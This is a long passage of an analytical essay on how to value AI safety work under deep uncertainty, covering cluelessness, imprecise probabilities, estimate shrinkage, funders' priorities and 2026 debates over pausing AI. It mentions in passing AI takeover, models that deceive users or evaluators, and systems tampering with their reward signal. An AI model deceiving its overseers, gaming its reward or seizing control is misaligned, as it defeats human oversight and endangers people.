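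MichaelStJules doubts that better aim helps, even if every dart hits the board. As a system's goals come closer to human ones, it may create more conscious beings and give its enemies more to threaten. The table doesn't show this possibility because it uses one average score for everything outside the bullseye. Byrnes answers that safety research also covers whether to give AI a full set of human values, and that researchers might decide on something more limited. This answer is reassuring only if developers follow the researchers' advice.

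### Foreseeable and unforeseeable effects

Every project also has effects that nobody can predict. *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, and those children's lives will have far larger effects than the help did. These effects are unlikely to cancel out, because when many independent effects are equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number.

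Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 point and leads to 10,000 later effects of +1 or −1 each. The later effects typically add up to about 80 points in either direction, so the chance that helping makes the world better is only about 50.4%. The expected value of helping is still +1, because the later effects average zero. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does.

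This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Critics point out that the answer can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If a book of unknown colour is either red or not red, the principle suggests a probability of one half that it is red, but if the options are red, blue, yellow or some other colour, it suggests a lower one. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails, but thinks a narrower version must hold for cases as symmetrical as the old lady's.

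Complex cluelessness arises when we have specific reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects than another, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. It saves children's lives, which probably affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign aid might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no justification for assuming they cancel out.

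Funding a safety team at an AI company seems to belong here. The team may prevent an accident, but it may also help the company sell its products and attract investment. An assessor can't cancel one effect against the other without estimating both. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

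Greaves herself isn't sure how serious the complex problem is. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Either it is a mistake to feel paralysed when choosing between charities, or something other than this problem explains the feeling.

### When the chance of helping is a range

Someone who can't weigh the arguments may be unwilling to give one number for the chance of helping. Greaves explores the idea that they should instead hold a set of every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out. If the project's chance of helping ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, its expected gain ranges from −0.9 to +0.9.

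| Chance of helping | Expected gain | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.45 | Better |
| 0.52 to 0.6 | +0.18 to +0.9 | Better |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.9 to +0.9 | No verdict |
| 0.4 to 0.48 | −0.9 to −0.18 | Worse |

A range doesn't always prevent a decision. What matters is whether it includes the break-even point of one half.

When the range of expected gains includes both negative and positive values, the project and doing nothing are incomparable, which isn't the same as being equally good. If the chance of helping were exactly 0.5, a guaranteed bonus of 0.3 points would make the project better than doing nothing. With a range of chances, the same bonus only moves the expected gain from between −0.9 and +0.9 to between −0.6 and +1.2, so the two options are still incomparable. The bonus would have to be more than 0.9 points to make the project better.

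Greaves compares three rules for such cases. A liberal rule allows any option unless another beats it on every probability in the set, so a funder may either run the project or do nothing. A restrictive rule allows an option only if no other beats it on any probability, so neither is allowed, even though the funder has to do one of them. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate which option is allowed. Greaves thinks this rule best captures why people find such choices uncomfortable, since they must act but there is no fact about what they may do.

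The liberal rule can let a funder refuse two projects that together are certain to produce a gain. Suppose one project gains 5 points if a theory about AI races is true and loses 4 if it is false, while another gains 5 if the theory is false and loses 4 if it is true. If the probability that the theory is true lies between 0.4 and 0.6, each project's expected gain lies between −0.4 and +1.4, so the funder may refuse either. But together the projects gain 1 point whether or not the theory is true. The philosopher Adam Elga has used pairs of bets like these to argue that rational people need precise probabilities. A defender of ranges can answer that the funder should judge the two projects together, because funding both is better than refusing both at every probability. This answer works if the funder knows about both projects in advance.

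### The argument from unawareness

Greaves's examples involve arguments that people already know about. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, adds the considerations that nobody has thought of yet. He calls the problem unawareness, and it has two parts. People imagine some outcomes too vaguely to evaluate them, such as "misaligned AIs take over", and they don't imagine other outcomes at all. His argument concerns impartial altruism, which counts the effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times. It has three premises:

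1. **Normative.** To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual.** If their understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no reason to expect the idealised version to rate one action higher, or to rate the two as equal. The actions are then incomparable, and neither a precise expected value nor a "best guess" changes that.
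3. **Empirical.** Because of unawareness, people's understanding of every pair of actions is that vague.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea how their actions will affect the universe as a whole.

The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement when they understand how something works and have a record of success with similar problems. Neither condition holds for the development of superintelligence or the settlement of space. People working on these problems have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good action look bad, which suggests that more remain undiscovered. The considerations they have found may also be a biased sample, since people are more likely to notice ideas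 that interest them.

A common reply is that unknown effects cancel out and should add nothing to the expected value, since nobody knows whether they help or harm. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration breaks this symmetry, because it also changes what someone should believe about the considerations still unknown. But the symmetry may have been sound before the discovery, just as the odds of a coin toss are even until the coin lands. DiGiovanni's better point is that people have already made many such discoveries, which suggest biases in several directions, so an assessor no longer starts without evidence about the unknown effects. When a commenter replied that the assessor should just correct for the bias, DiGiovanni answered that it is unclear what the overall correction should be.

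It is also unclear how much vagueness is too much. DiGiovanni sets the threshold at the point where the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, as it does when the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument, objects that nobody knows where that point is. Someone whose range starts at 0.51 instead of 0.49 will go ahead with the project, and the evidence is unlikely to favour one figure over the other.

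The conclusion also applies to every pair of actions, so it leaves no impartial reason to prefer saving a drowning child to walking past. Some critics find this so implausible that they would rather reject a premise. DiGiovanni replies that people can't directly perceive which action has the better total consequences, so they shouldn't trust an intuition about the total over the argument. His reply is stronger for AI policy than for the drowning child, because the intuition about the child may be more secure than any of the three premises.

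### Is a best guess still required?

The simplest reply is that people have to choose, and doing nothing is a choice that can also backfire. On this view, a funder who has to accept or reject a project should make their best estimate of the chance that it will help and act on that estimate, even if doing so feels uncomfortable.

DiGiovanni agrees that the funder must choose, but not that having to choose gives an impartial reason for either option. This seems right, since having to pick one of two sealed boxes gives a person no evidence about what is inside. The funder can decide on other grounds, such as a promise to the people running the project. The reply still shows that cluelessness is no argument for doing nothing, because doing nothing is just as hard to justify on impartial grounds.

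Critics therefore add that best guesses are at least slightly better than chance. Skilled forecasters beat chance on difficult geopolitical questions, often with little thought, so their guesses about AI projects may contain some information too. If the chance of helping is 51%, the project has an expected gain of 0.09. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that people's intuitions about total consequences tend to be right. Forecasters can check within months whether a war has ended, but they can't check how a grant affected the next million years.

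Whether a forecaster can tell if an intervention will help or harm depends a good deal on which effects count. A forecaster could be reliably better than chance at predicting whether a new test will catch deceptive models within two years, but have no such record on whether catching them makes the distant future better. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today can use the two-year forecast without settling the harder question about the distant future.

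Another argument for precise numbers is that people without them can lose money through a series of trades. Someone who finds the project and doing nothing incomparable could swap the project plus a small bonus for doing nothing, then swap doing nothing for the project without the bonus. Each swap looks permissible, but the person has lost the bonus. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes people must ignore their earlier choices when making later ones. Someone who remembers the bonus can refuse the last swap.

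### Thinking ahead

Byrnes argues that some safety research meets a much less demanding standard. He compares two equally skilled teams that have an hour before they play a new board game. One studies the rulebook and plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Neither team has feedback, and the planners' ideas may turn out to be poor, but most people would bet on the planners.

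The analogy is convincing about understanding a problem, but less so about the effects of the research. Studying the rules of a board game doesn't change the game, but published safety research can change how developers build AI, what investors fund and which risks other researchers worry about. MichaelStJules accepts that private research is mostly harmless apart from the time it takes, but doesn't accept that this makes it good in expectation. Publishing may help people with different values make trade-offs that the researcher would reject.

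Byrnes then distinguishes two kinds of publication. The first kind helps on some plausible views and does no harm on any, while the second might help or harm. He would publish the first kind without worrying about cluelessness, such as an analysis of what happens if radiation flips a single bit in an AI system's memory and reverses its goal. In the terms used above, such work has an expected gain between zero and some positive number, so it is never worse than doing nothing. Byrnes thinks most technical work is like this, while MichaelStJules thinks almost none is.

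Byrnes also objects to treating every imaginable side effect as a reason not to act. A firefighter, for example, doesn't withhold water because wetting a wall might have unknown consequences. On this view, only a comparably clear harm should outweigh a clear benefit. This rule is sensible for vague worries, but it doesn't settle the cases above, where the possible harm, such as a premature launch or a race between governments, is as specific as the intended benefit.

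### Does research escape the objection?

Some people respond to cluelessness by saving money, studying the problem and deciding later. Value-of-information reasoning suggests that this can work even when the chance of helping is a range rather than a single number. For example, a funder could test whether the project would help and run it only if the result is favourable.

| Chance of helping | Run it now | Do nothing | Perfect test first | 80% accurate test first |
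|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Running the project and doing nothing are incomparable, but testing is better than both at every probability in the range. With the 80% test, it is better by at least 0.9 points, so the funder should test if the test costs less than that, and doesn't need a best guess of the probability to decide.

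The result depends on knowing how accurate the test is. If the chance of helping is 0.4 and the accuracy is below 60%, a funder who follows the test does worse than one who does nothing. A funder who knows only that the accuracy is between 50% and 80% therefore can't tell whether following the test is better than doing nothing. Side effects can create the same uncertainty. If the research might add or subtract 2 points in some other way, such as by giving developers an idea for a more powerful system, the range again includes both gains and losses.

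DiGiovanni objects to leaving the problem to future generations because research and saving also have distant consequences, many of which people are unaware of. His full argument counts every effect, so it applies to research too. But research avoids the narrower problem of a single project that could do either good or harm. The case for this is strongest when the research is inexpensive, the researchers can keep dangerous findings private, and an experiment can answer the question.

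*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends spreading effort across causes and moral views instead. A commenter pointed out that this makes sense for someone who thinks safety work is slightly more likely to help than harm, but not for someone with no idea which is more likely. The essay's author admitted to not knowing which was more likely and leaning towards causes with shorter chains of effects, such as caring for family or local animals.

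A numerical example illustrates the commenter's distinction. If the original project is divided into a hundred independent ones, each a hundredth of the size and with a 0.55 chance of helping, the total expected gain is still 0.45, but the chance of doing good overall rises from 55% to about 82%. If each project's chance of helping is instead somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the total expected gain is still between −0.9 and +0.9. Diversifying also does little if all the projects could backfire for the same reason, such as speeding up AI.

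### Shrinking uncertain estimates

A more practical sceptic accepts precise estimates but doesn't take them at face value. People who pick the highest of many uncertain estimates tend to pick one that is too high. Suppose ten projects are each really worth 1 point, and the typical error in estimating them is 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 16 points on average.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the assessor would have expected of a typical project before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, then

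adjusted estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

where *w* = *s*₀² / (*s*₀² + *s*²). Here *s*₀ is the standard deviation of the true values of such projects, and *s* is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. The weight *w* falls roughly with the square of the error once the error is large, so an estimate with ten times the error gets about a hundredth of the weight.

Suppose typical projects are worth 1 point per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 1. Trials show that a health charity is worth 3 points, with an error of 0.5. A rough calculation gives an AI project 100 points, with an error of 10. The charity's estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the typical value gets the rest, so the adjusted estimate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. The AI project's estimate gets a weight of only 1/101, so its adjusted estimate is about 2.0. The charity ranks higher, even though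 the AI project's original estimate was 33 times as large.

There are good reasons to make some adjustment of this kind. The charity evaluator GiveWell checked a published estimate that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. It found five errors in the spreadsheet, and correcting them raised the figure to $326.43. If an estimate based on medical trials can be wrong by a factor of nearly 100, an estimate of a project's effect on the distant future could be much further off.

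But the adjustment doesn't always favour the proven cause. If the AI estimate's error is 5 instead of 10, its adjusted value is about 4.8, well above the charity's. The result is the same if the error stays at 10 but the true values of projects have a standard deviation of 2. A bell curve poorly describes the belief that a few projects achieve vastly more than the rest, and a sceptic who holds that belief should shrink high estimates less. The adjustment should also be made only once, so an assessor who has already lowered a project's chance of helping to 0.55 out of caution shouldn't shrink the resulting 0.45 again for the same reason.

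Shrinking a positive estimate toward a prior mean of zero or more changes its size but never makes it negative, however uncertain the estimate is, so the adjustment can't reveal that a project will start a race. It also doesn't answer DiGiovanni, who would ask why the prior should have one precise mean and standard deviation. The same difficulty applies to bednets, because trials can measure how many children they save but not what a larger population does over the following centuries. The sceptic's preference for the proven charity therefore depends on assuming that its unmeasured effects average close to zero, an assumption that Greaves and DiGiovanni both reject.

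## How the idea has been used to set priorities

Funders, career advisers and governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone settles these disputes. Many of them expect AI to be good on average but disagree about what to do. Some conclude that preventing disaster deserves more money, while others think slowing AI down is the greater danger.

### Open Philanthropy's bet in 2016

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, its leader, Karnofsky, expected AI to do more good than harm. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed benefits such as faster diagnosis and fewer traffic accidents. He added that technological development had usually been highly beneficial, often despite pessimistic predictions.

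He judged the cause by three criteria: how much is at stake (importance), how little others are doing (neglectedness), and whether extra work would help (tractability). People who want a number often multiply them:

gain per extra dollar = gain from solving 1% of the problem × percentage solved by 1% more resources × percentage by which a dollar raises resources

Suppose 225 points are at stake, 1% more resources would solve 0.02% of the problem, and the field spends $100 million a year. An extra $1 million would increase spending by 1% and gain 0.02% × 225 = 0.045 points. If the field already spent $1 billion, the same grant would gain a tenth as much. The average effect of AI doesn't appear in the formula, so a funder can expect AI to go well and still rank the cause first.

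On importance, Karnofsky put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI within twenty years. He thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh the 90% chance that it wouldn't arrive by then. He could think of no other development with a similar chance of being as transformative and such a large gap between its best and worst imaginable outcomes. He was arguing from the spread of possible outcomes, though he considered the extremes rather than the variance.

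Open Philanthropy's leader expected a good outcome from AI, but he funded work on the risks because they were more neglected than the benefits, which already attracted plenty of money. Among the risks, he chose misuse and catastrophic accidents over unemployment, since job losses would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and receive more attention from others.

Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because this objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives within twenty years, which is also the scenario where early work matters most. He had also learned of problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal.

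Karnofsky also thought that efforts to address AI risk could easily do harm. Publicity could lead to exaggerated media stories and then to regulation, which he expected to be unhelpful at the time. He therefore preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios, especially training more people to think about the risks. The initial investment was mostly senior staff time, because few projects were ready for large grants.

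To test the case, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had conversations with 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so this is weak evidence that the field agreed.

Alexander Berger now runs the organisation under its new name, Coefficient Giving. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he recalled the early reasoning in simpler terms, as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This description covers importance but not tractability, which had worried Karnofsky more.

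### What Coefficient Giving does now

Berger was at first sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he writes that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He describes a diversified approach that does not rely on a single theory of how to make AI go well and favours work that seems good across many possible futures.

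Berger's best evidence for early funding is a training programme now called MATS. It received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains about 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure doesn't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, or how much their work has reduced any risk. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS.

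AI giving rose dramatically in 2026, although the letter had warned that it might not. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

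It gives two main reasons for moving faster. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may follow. Organisations can use those donations well only if they have had time to hire and plan. These reasons concern leverage and timing, and don't require a more pessimistic view of AI's average effect.

The sixfold rise needs justification, because extra money usually achieves less as a field grows. If each doubling of a budget does the same amount of good, the last dollar of a budget six times as large does one sixth as much good as the last dollar of the original, so the expansion makes sense if the work has become at least six times as valuable for a given budget. A rise from 10% to 60% in the chance of transformative AI within the relevant period would be enough on its own. Better research opportunities could also help, and Berger reports that more capable models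 have made safety experiments easier. The total is still tiny compared with the 5% of GDP a year that Jones's estimates could justify.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions since 2016, when Karnofsky wanted to get a lot of input and reflect a good deal before making major grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and an initial $10 million grant for a mathematics institute took 12 days from the first conversation.

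In the earlier example of a project that could backfire, the expected gain was 9*p* − 4.5, where *p* is the chance that the project helps. A careful funder with *p* = 0.65 can expect to gain 1.35 points per project. A faster funder with *p* = 0.55 can expect only 0.45, so it must fund three times as many projects to do as much good. Nobody has published figures that would show whether faster approval has lowered *p*. Experienced grantmakers may lose little by skipping steps that only added delay.

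According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme now has a broader name, "Navigating Transformative AI", but the vast majority of the work it funds still aims to reduce catastrophic risk. A separate call for proposals, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), offers $10–30 million for work on AI's risks and benefits for health and wellbeing, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries.

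These reasons are the individual views of the people who gave them. When Open Philanthropy introduced a collection of its staff's writings on AI, it said that it had no "institutional view" and that staff and grantees often disagreed.

### Advice to donors and job seekers

The clearest appeal to variance comes from advice to individual donors. Giving What We Can's *Beneficial artificial intelligence* recommends the cause because AI's effects could be "either extremely good, or extremely bad". Like the argument from large impacts, this reasoning doesn't show that a donation would change which outcome occurs.

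*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, career advice from 80,000 Hours, also presents AI as both a threat and an opportunity. It argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, that this could transform society very quickly, and that such rapid change would bring existential risks. It adds that work on these problems is tractable but neglected. The benefits could be enormous, but 80,000 Hours ranks the problem first mainly because of the worst outcomes.

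In the audio version of *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) responds to the objection that technology has usually been good for humanity. She agrees that this is true overall but says it may not hold for AI. She thinks people should prepare for a rapid transformation even if it has only a 10% chance of happening. She also admits that the uncertainty makes it harder to compare AI with other problems, such as factory farming.

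Estimates of the risk vary widely. Qureshi cites a 2022 tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Work that removes a given fraction of the risk is worth about eight times as much under the experts' estimate as under the superforecasters'.

Qureshi uses expected value, tempered by common sense, to answer people who worry about spending a career on a problem that may never arise. She concludes that the expected value of helping is very high because the stakes are high and the probabilities aren't very low. But one person may not be able to affect a problem, even if it is huge and probable. Her evidence that one person can affect this one is fairly thin. She notes that people choose how to design and deploy AI, which gives them some influence, and that only a few thousand people work on the most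 important risks, compared with over 8,000 employees at the World Health Organization.

The number of people working on the problem has also grown since Garfinkel guessed in 2018 that there were fewer than a hundred. If each doubling of the workforce achieves the same amount, adding one person to 3,000 achieves a thirtieth as much as adding one to 100. The cause could still be an excellent choice if the danger is closer and the work more practical than in 2018, but a newcomer shouldn't rely on the old argument that it is neglected.

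Qureshi argues more convincingly that some people should work on AI so that together they have the best chance of success. Suppose 3,000 people each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making a decisive contribution. Almost all of them will fail, but there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. This calculation holds only if their chances are independent. If AI never becomes dangerous, or they all misunderstand the problem in the same way, they will all fail.

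### Making good futures better

All of this advice gives priority to preventing disaster. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, asks whether people should put more effort into raising the value of the futures in which humanity survives. As Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains, he uses a model with two factors:

value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

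Forethought's *Better Futures* defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Human extinction and some kinds of AI takeover would count as such a loss.

Suppose Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best future people could realistically achieve. The future's expected value is their product, 0.08.

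| Change | New expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all risk of not surviving | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Make every surviving future the best possible | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Raise Surviving by one percentage point | 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 0.001 |
| Raise Flourishing by 0.01 | 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088 | 0.008 |

On these figures, there is 36 times as much to gain from Flourishing as from Surviving. But the model multiplies the two factors, so a 1% proportional improvement in either adds the same value. Flourishing offers more only because it has more room to improve. If Flourishing were already 0.9, eliminating the risk of not surviving would gain 0.18, while perfecting the surviving futures would gain only 0.08.

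Priority also depends on how tractable each problem is. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is larger in scale and more neglected than Surviving, but probably less tractable, and concludes that the two deserve roughly similar priority. A laboratory can test whether a model deceives its users, but it is much less clear how to test whether a society is on course for an excellent future. Even with these figures, Surviving takes priority if solving a given share of the problem is more than 36 times as hard for Flourishing.

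In the model, survival is also worthless if the futures in which humanity survives have an average value of zero, and harmful if their average value is negative. The earlier dispute about whether the long-run future is good therefore affects this argument, although someone who doubts that it will be good has a stronger reason to work on improving it.

MacAskill's argument concerns the average, and it shows why a funder shouldn't treat a narrower spread as a goal in itself. Raising B's good outcome from +100 to +110 adds 6 points to its expected value, as much as moving about 2.7 percentage points of probability from the bad outcome to the good one. It also raises the standard deviation from about 110 to 115. Nobody is worse off, but an assessor who penalised variance would count the wider spread against the change.

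Funders have so far put much less money into this idea than into preventing catastrophes. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, lists "Flourishing Futures" among the areas its new fund for transformative AI will consider, but expects only a small minority of grants to go to work beyond catastrophic risk.

### Spreading work across uncertain dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for the arrival of transformative AI and an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. This uncertainty is about when AI will arrive, not how good or bad its effects will be, so someone certain that AI will go well could share it.

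He thinks people should neither rely on one date nor wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until the events begin. A forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI early, shows the risk of relying on one date. It gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

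Ord recommends that society put more effort into preparing for AI to arrive early than the probability alone would warrant, because that is when people will be least prepared. A simple model shows how this can follow without any risk aversion. Suppose a funder divides a budget between early and late arrival, and each doubling of the money spent on either buys the same amount of preparation. If preparation is equally valuable in both cases and early arrival has a 28% chance, early arrival should get 28% of the budget. If preparation is twice as valuable when AI comes early, that share rises to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.72), or about 44%. Diminishing returns alone may explain why a funder spreads money across dates.

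Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk are neglecting slower projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. To match a quick project, it would have to be about 1.25 times as valuable if it takes effect before transformative AI arrives. A project that takes until 2038, his median date for that arrival, would have to be twice as valuable.

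Work on AI safety may also be worth more now because fewer people are doing it. If that doubled the value of quick work, the book would need to be 2.5 times as valuable. Ord takes this into account and guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI's arrival takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after considering it. This is a rough judgement, but it counts against ruling out every slow project just because AI might come soon.

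Coefficient Giving partly follows this approach. Most of its AI teams hedge across possible arrival dates for transformative AI, while one team plans specifically for its arrival within the next few years. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of its work is worth doing even if AI arrives much later.

### Delay as the main cost

Accelerationists also expect AI's impact to be positive on average, but conclude that the main danger is building it too slowly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown of AI will cost lives, and called preventable deaths caused by holding it back "a form of murder". Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion.

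If AI would save lives, delay would lose some of them, and advocates of a pause should count that loss. But a positive average supports speed only if the extra time wouldn't improve the odds enough. This is clearly true of technology A, whose good outcome is certain. For technology B in the earlier example, a ten-year delay lost 5 points of benefits and was worthwhile if it moved more than about 2.2 percentage points of probability from the bad outcome to the good one. An accelerationist therefore needs to argue that safety work would achieve less than this, or that waiting would bring other harms, such as a less careful rival taking the lead.

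The usual evidence for optimism about AI is that past technologies have mostly turned out well. Karnofsky accepted this evidence too. It is a good reason to expect ordinary benefits from AI, but much weaker evidence against a rare catastrophe. If fifty major technologies had each carried an independent 1% chance of destroying civilisation, there would still have been a 61% chance that none of them did. We also could not find such a catastrophe in the historical record, because nobody would be here to consult it if one had happened.

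The accelerationists and Open Philanthropy's founders may agree about the average outcome but disagree about how bad and how likely the worst outcomes are, and about whether anyone can do anything useful about them in advance.

### AI as a normal technology

Another objection to the funders' approach is that AI will change society too slowly to justify emergency measures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because companies and institutions take time to adopt new methods. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine.

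They expect AI to bring many of the problems that came with earlier technologies, such as inequality. But they reject policies that depend on a particular probability of extinction, because they think nobody can estimate that probability reliably enough. They recommend doing research to reduce uncertainty and making society resilient enough to absorb harm and recover, whichever forecast proves right. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences.

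To put the disagreement about restrictions in numbers, suppose strict controls gain 20 points if AI becomes uncontrollably powerful but lose 10 if it develops like a normal technology. Suppose also that better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics gain 5 either way. If the probability of uncontrollable AI is *p*, the controls have an expected value of 30*p* − 10, so they beat the defences only if *p* is above 50%. Someone who can only narrow *p* to between 20% and 70% can't rank the two by expected value, but knows that the defences will help in both cases.

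This resembles Karnofsky's preference for work that is useful in many scenarios, although he also gave special weight to the highest stakes. The argument is less persuasive if the defences fail when they are needed most. If they provided no benefit against uncontrollable AI, they would be worth 5(1 − *p*), and the controls would be better once *p* exceeded about 43%. Resilience also cannot help if nobody recovers, so the recommendation depends partly on the forecast of slow change, which it was meant not to rely on.

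### The dispute over pace in 2026

Official assessments tend to describe the spread of outcomes without calculating an average. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described possible futures for general-purpose AI ranging from very positive to very negative. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt unnecessary or ineffective rules, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared. The panel stressed that people's choices will shape the outcome, but left those choices to governments.

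By September 2026, some company leaders were arguing for slower AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed with the call to slow down and pledged that OpenAI would also accept evaluators.

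These steps make sense in terms of information and leverage. Evaluators could show whether a system is dangerous before its release, and coordination reduces the risk that a rival launches while others are testing. In the earlier calculation, increasing a rival's chance of waiting from 40% to 90% raised a study's value by about 25 points. Someone can favor slowing down for these reasons and still expect AI to be good on average. The first step is much easier than the other two, since a company can admit evaluators without falling behind competitors.

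Politicians disagreed more. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would outlaw building superintelligent AI. President Trump opposed a ban because he wanted America to lead the AI race. His reasoning uses the rival baseline, in which the alternative to American AI is AI built by another country. That baseline gives much less support for refusing an agreement that would also bind the rival.

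On 3 October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, called for a pause in AI development. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to show that fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome.

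Irving's case rests on the worst outcome and on leverage, and he doubts that experts will settle their disputes before it is too late to change course. His case differs from the usual one for waiting, which is that people will soon know more. A pause could still help by giving researchers time to make AI safer, or by postponing the point when it is too late. But an advocate needs to explain which of these a pause would achieve and how long that would take, because a pause that changed neither the odds nor what people knew would only postpone the same risk.

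Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation to which Coefficient Giving recently awarded $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. In 2016, Karnofsky worried that people funded to study AI risk would have an incentive to attract attention to it and so encourage premature regulation. Irving's long experience in the field gives his view some weight, but the concern about incentives applies to him too. Karnofsky was writing about systems that he thought posed few risks, so his objection to regulation then isn't an objection to a pause now.

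Public opinion leans towards a pause. Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue, and 22% didn't know. Support for a pause was 58% on the left and 44% on the right, based on respondents' votes in the 2024 presidential election. Both groups were less likely than the whole sample to answer "don't know", so people in neither group must have been considerably more likely to give that answer.

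In the same poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, so at least 15% of the sample saw at least a moderate risk but didn't choose a pause. They may have expected large benefits, doubted that a pause would work or worried about foreign rivals. The answers don't show which of these reasons applied, but asking whether people would support a pause that other countries also observed would help.
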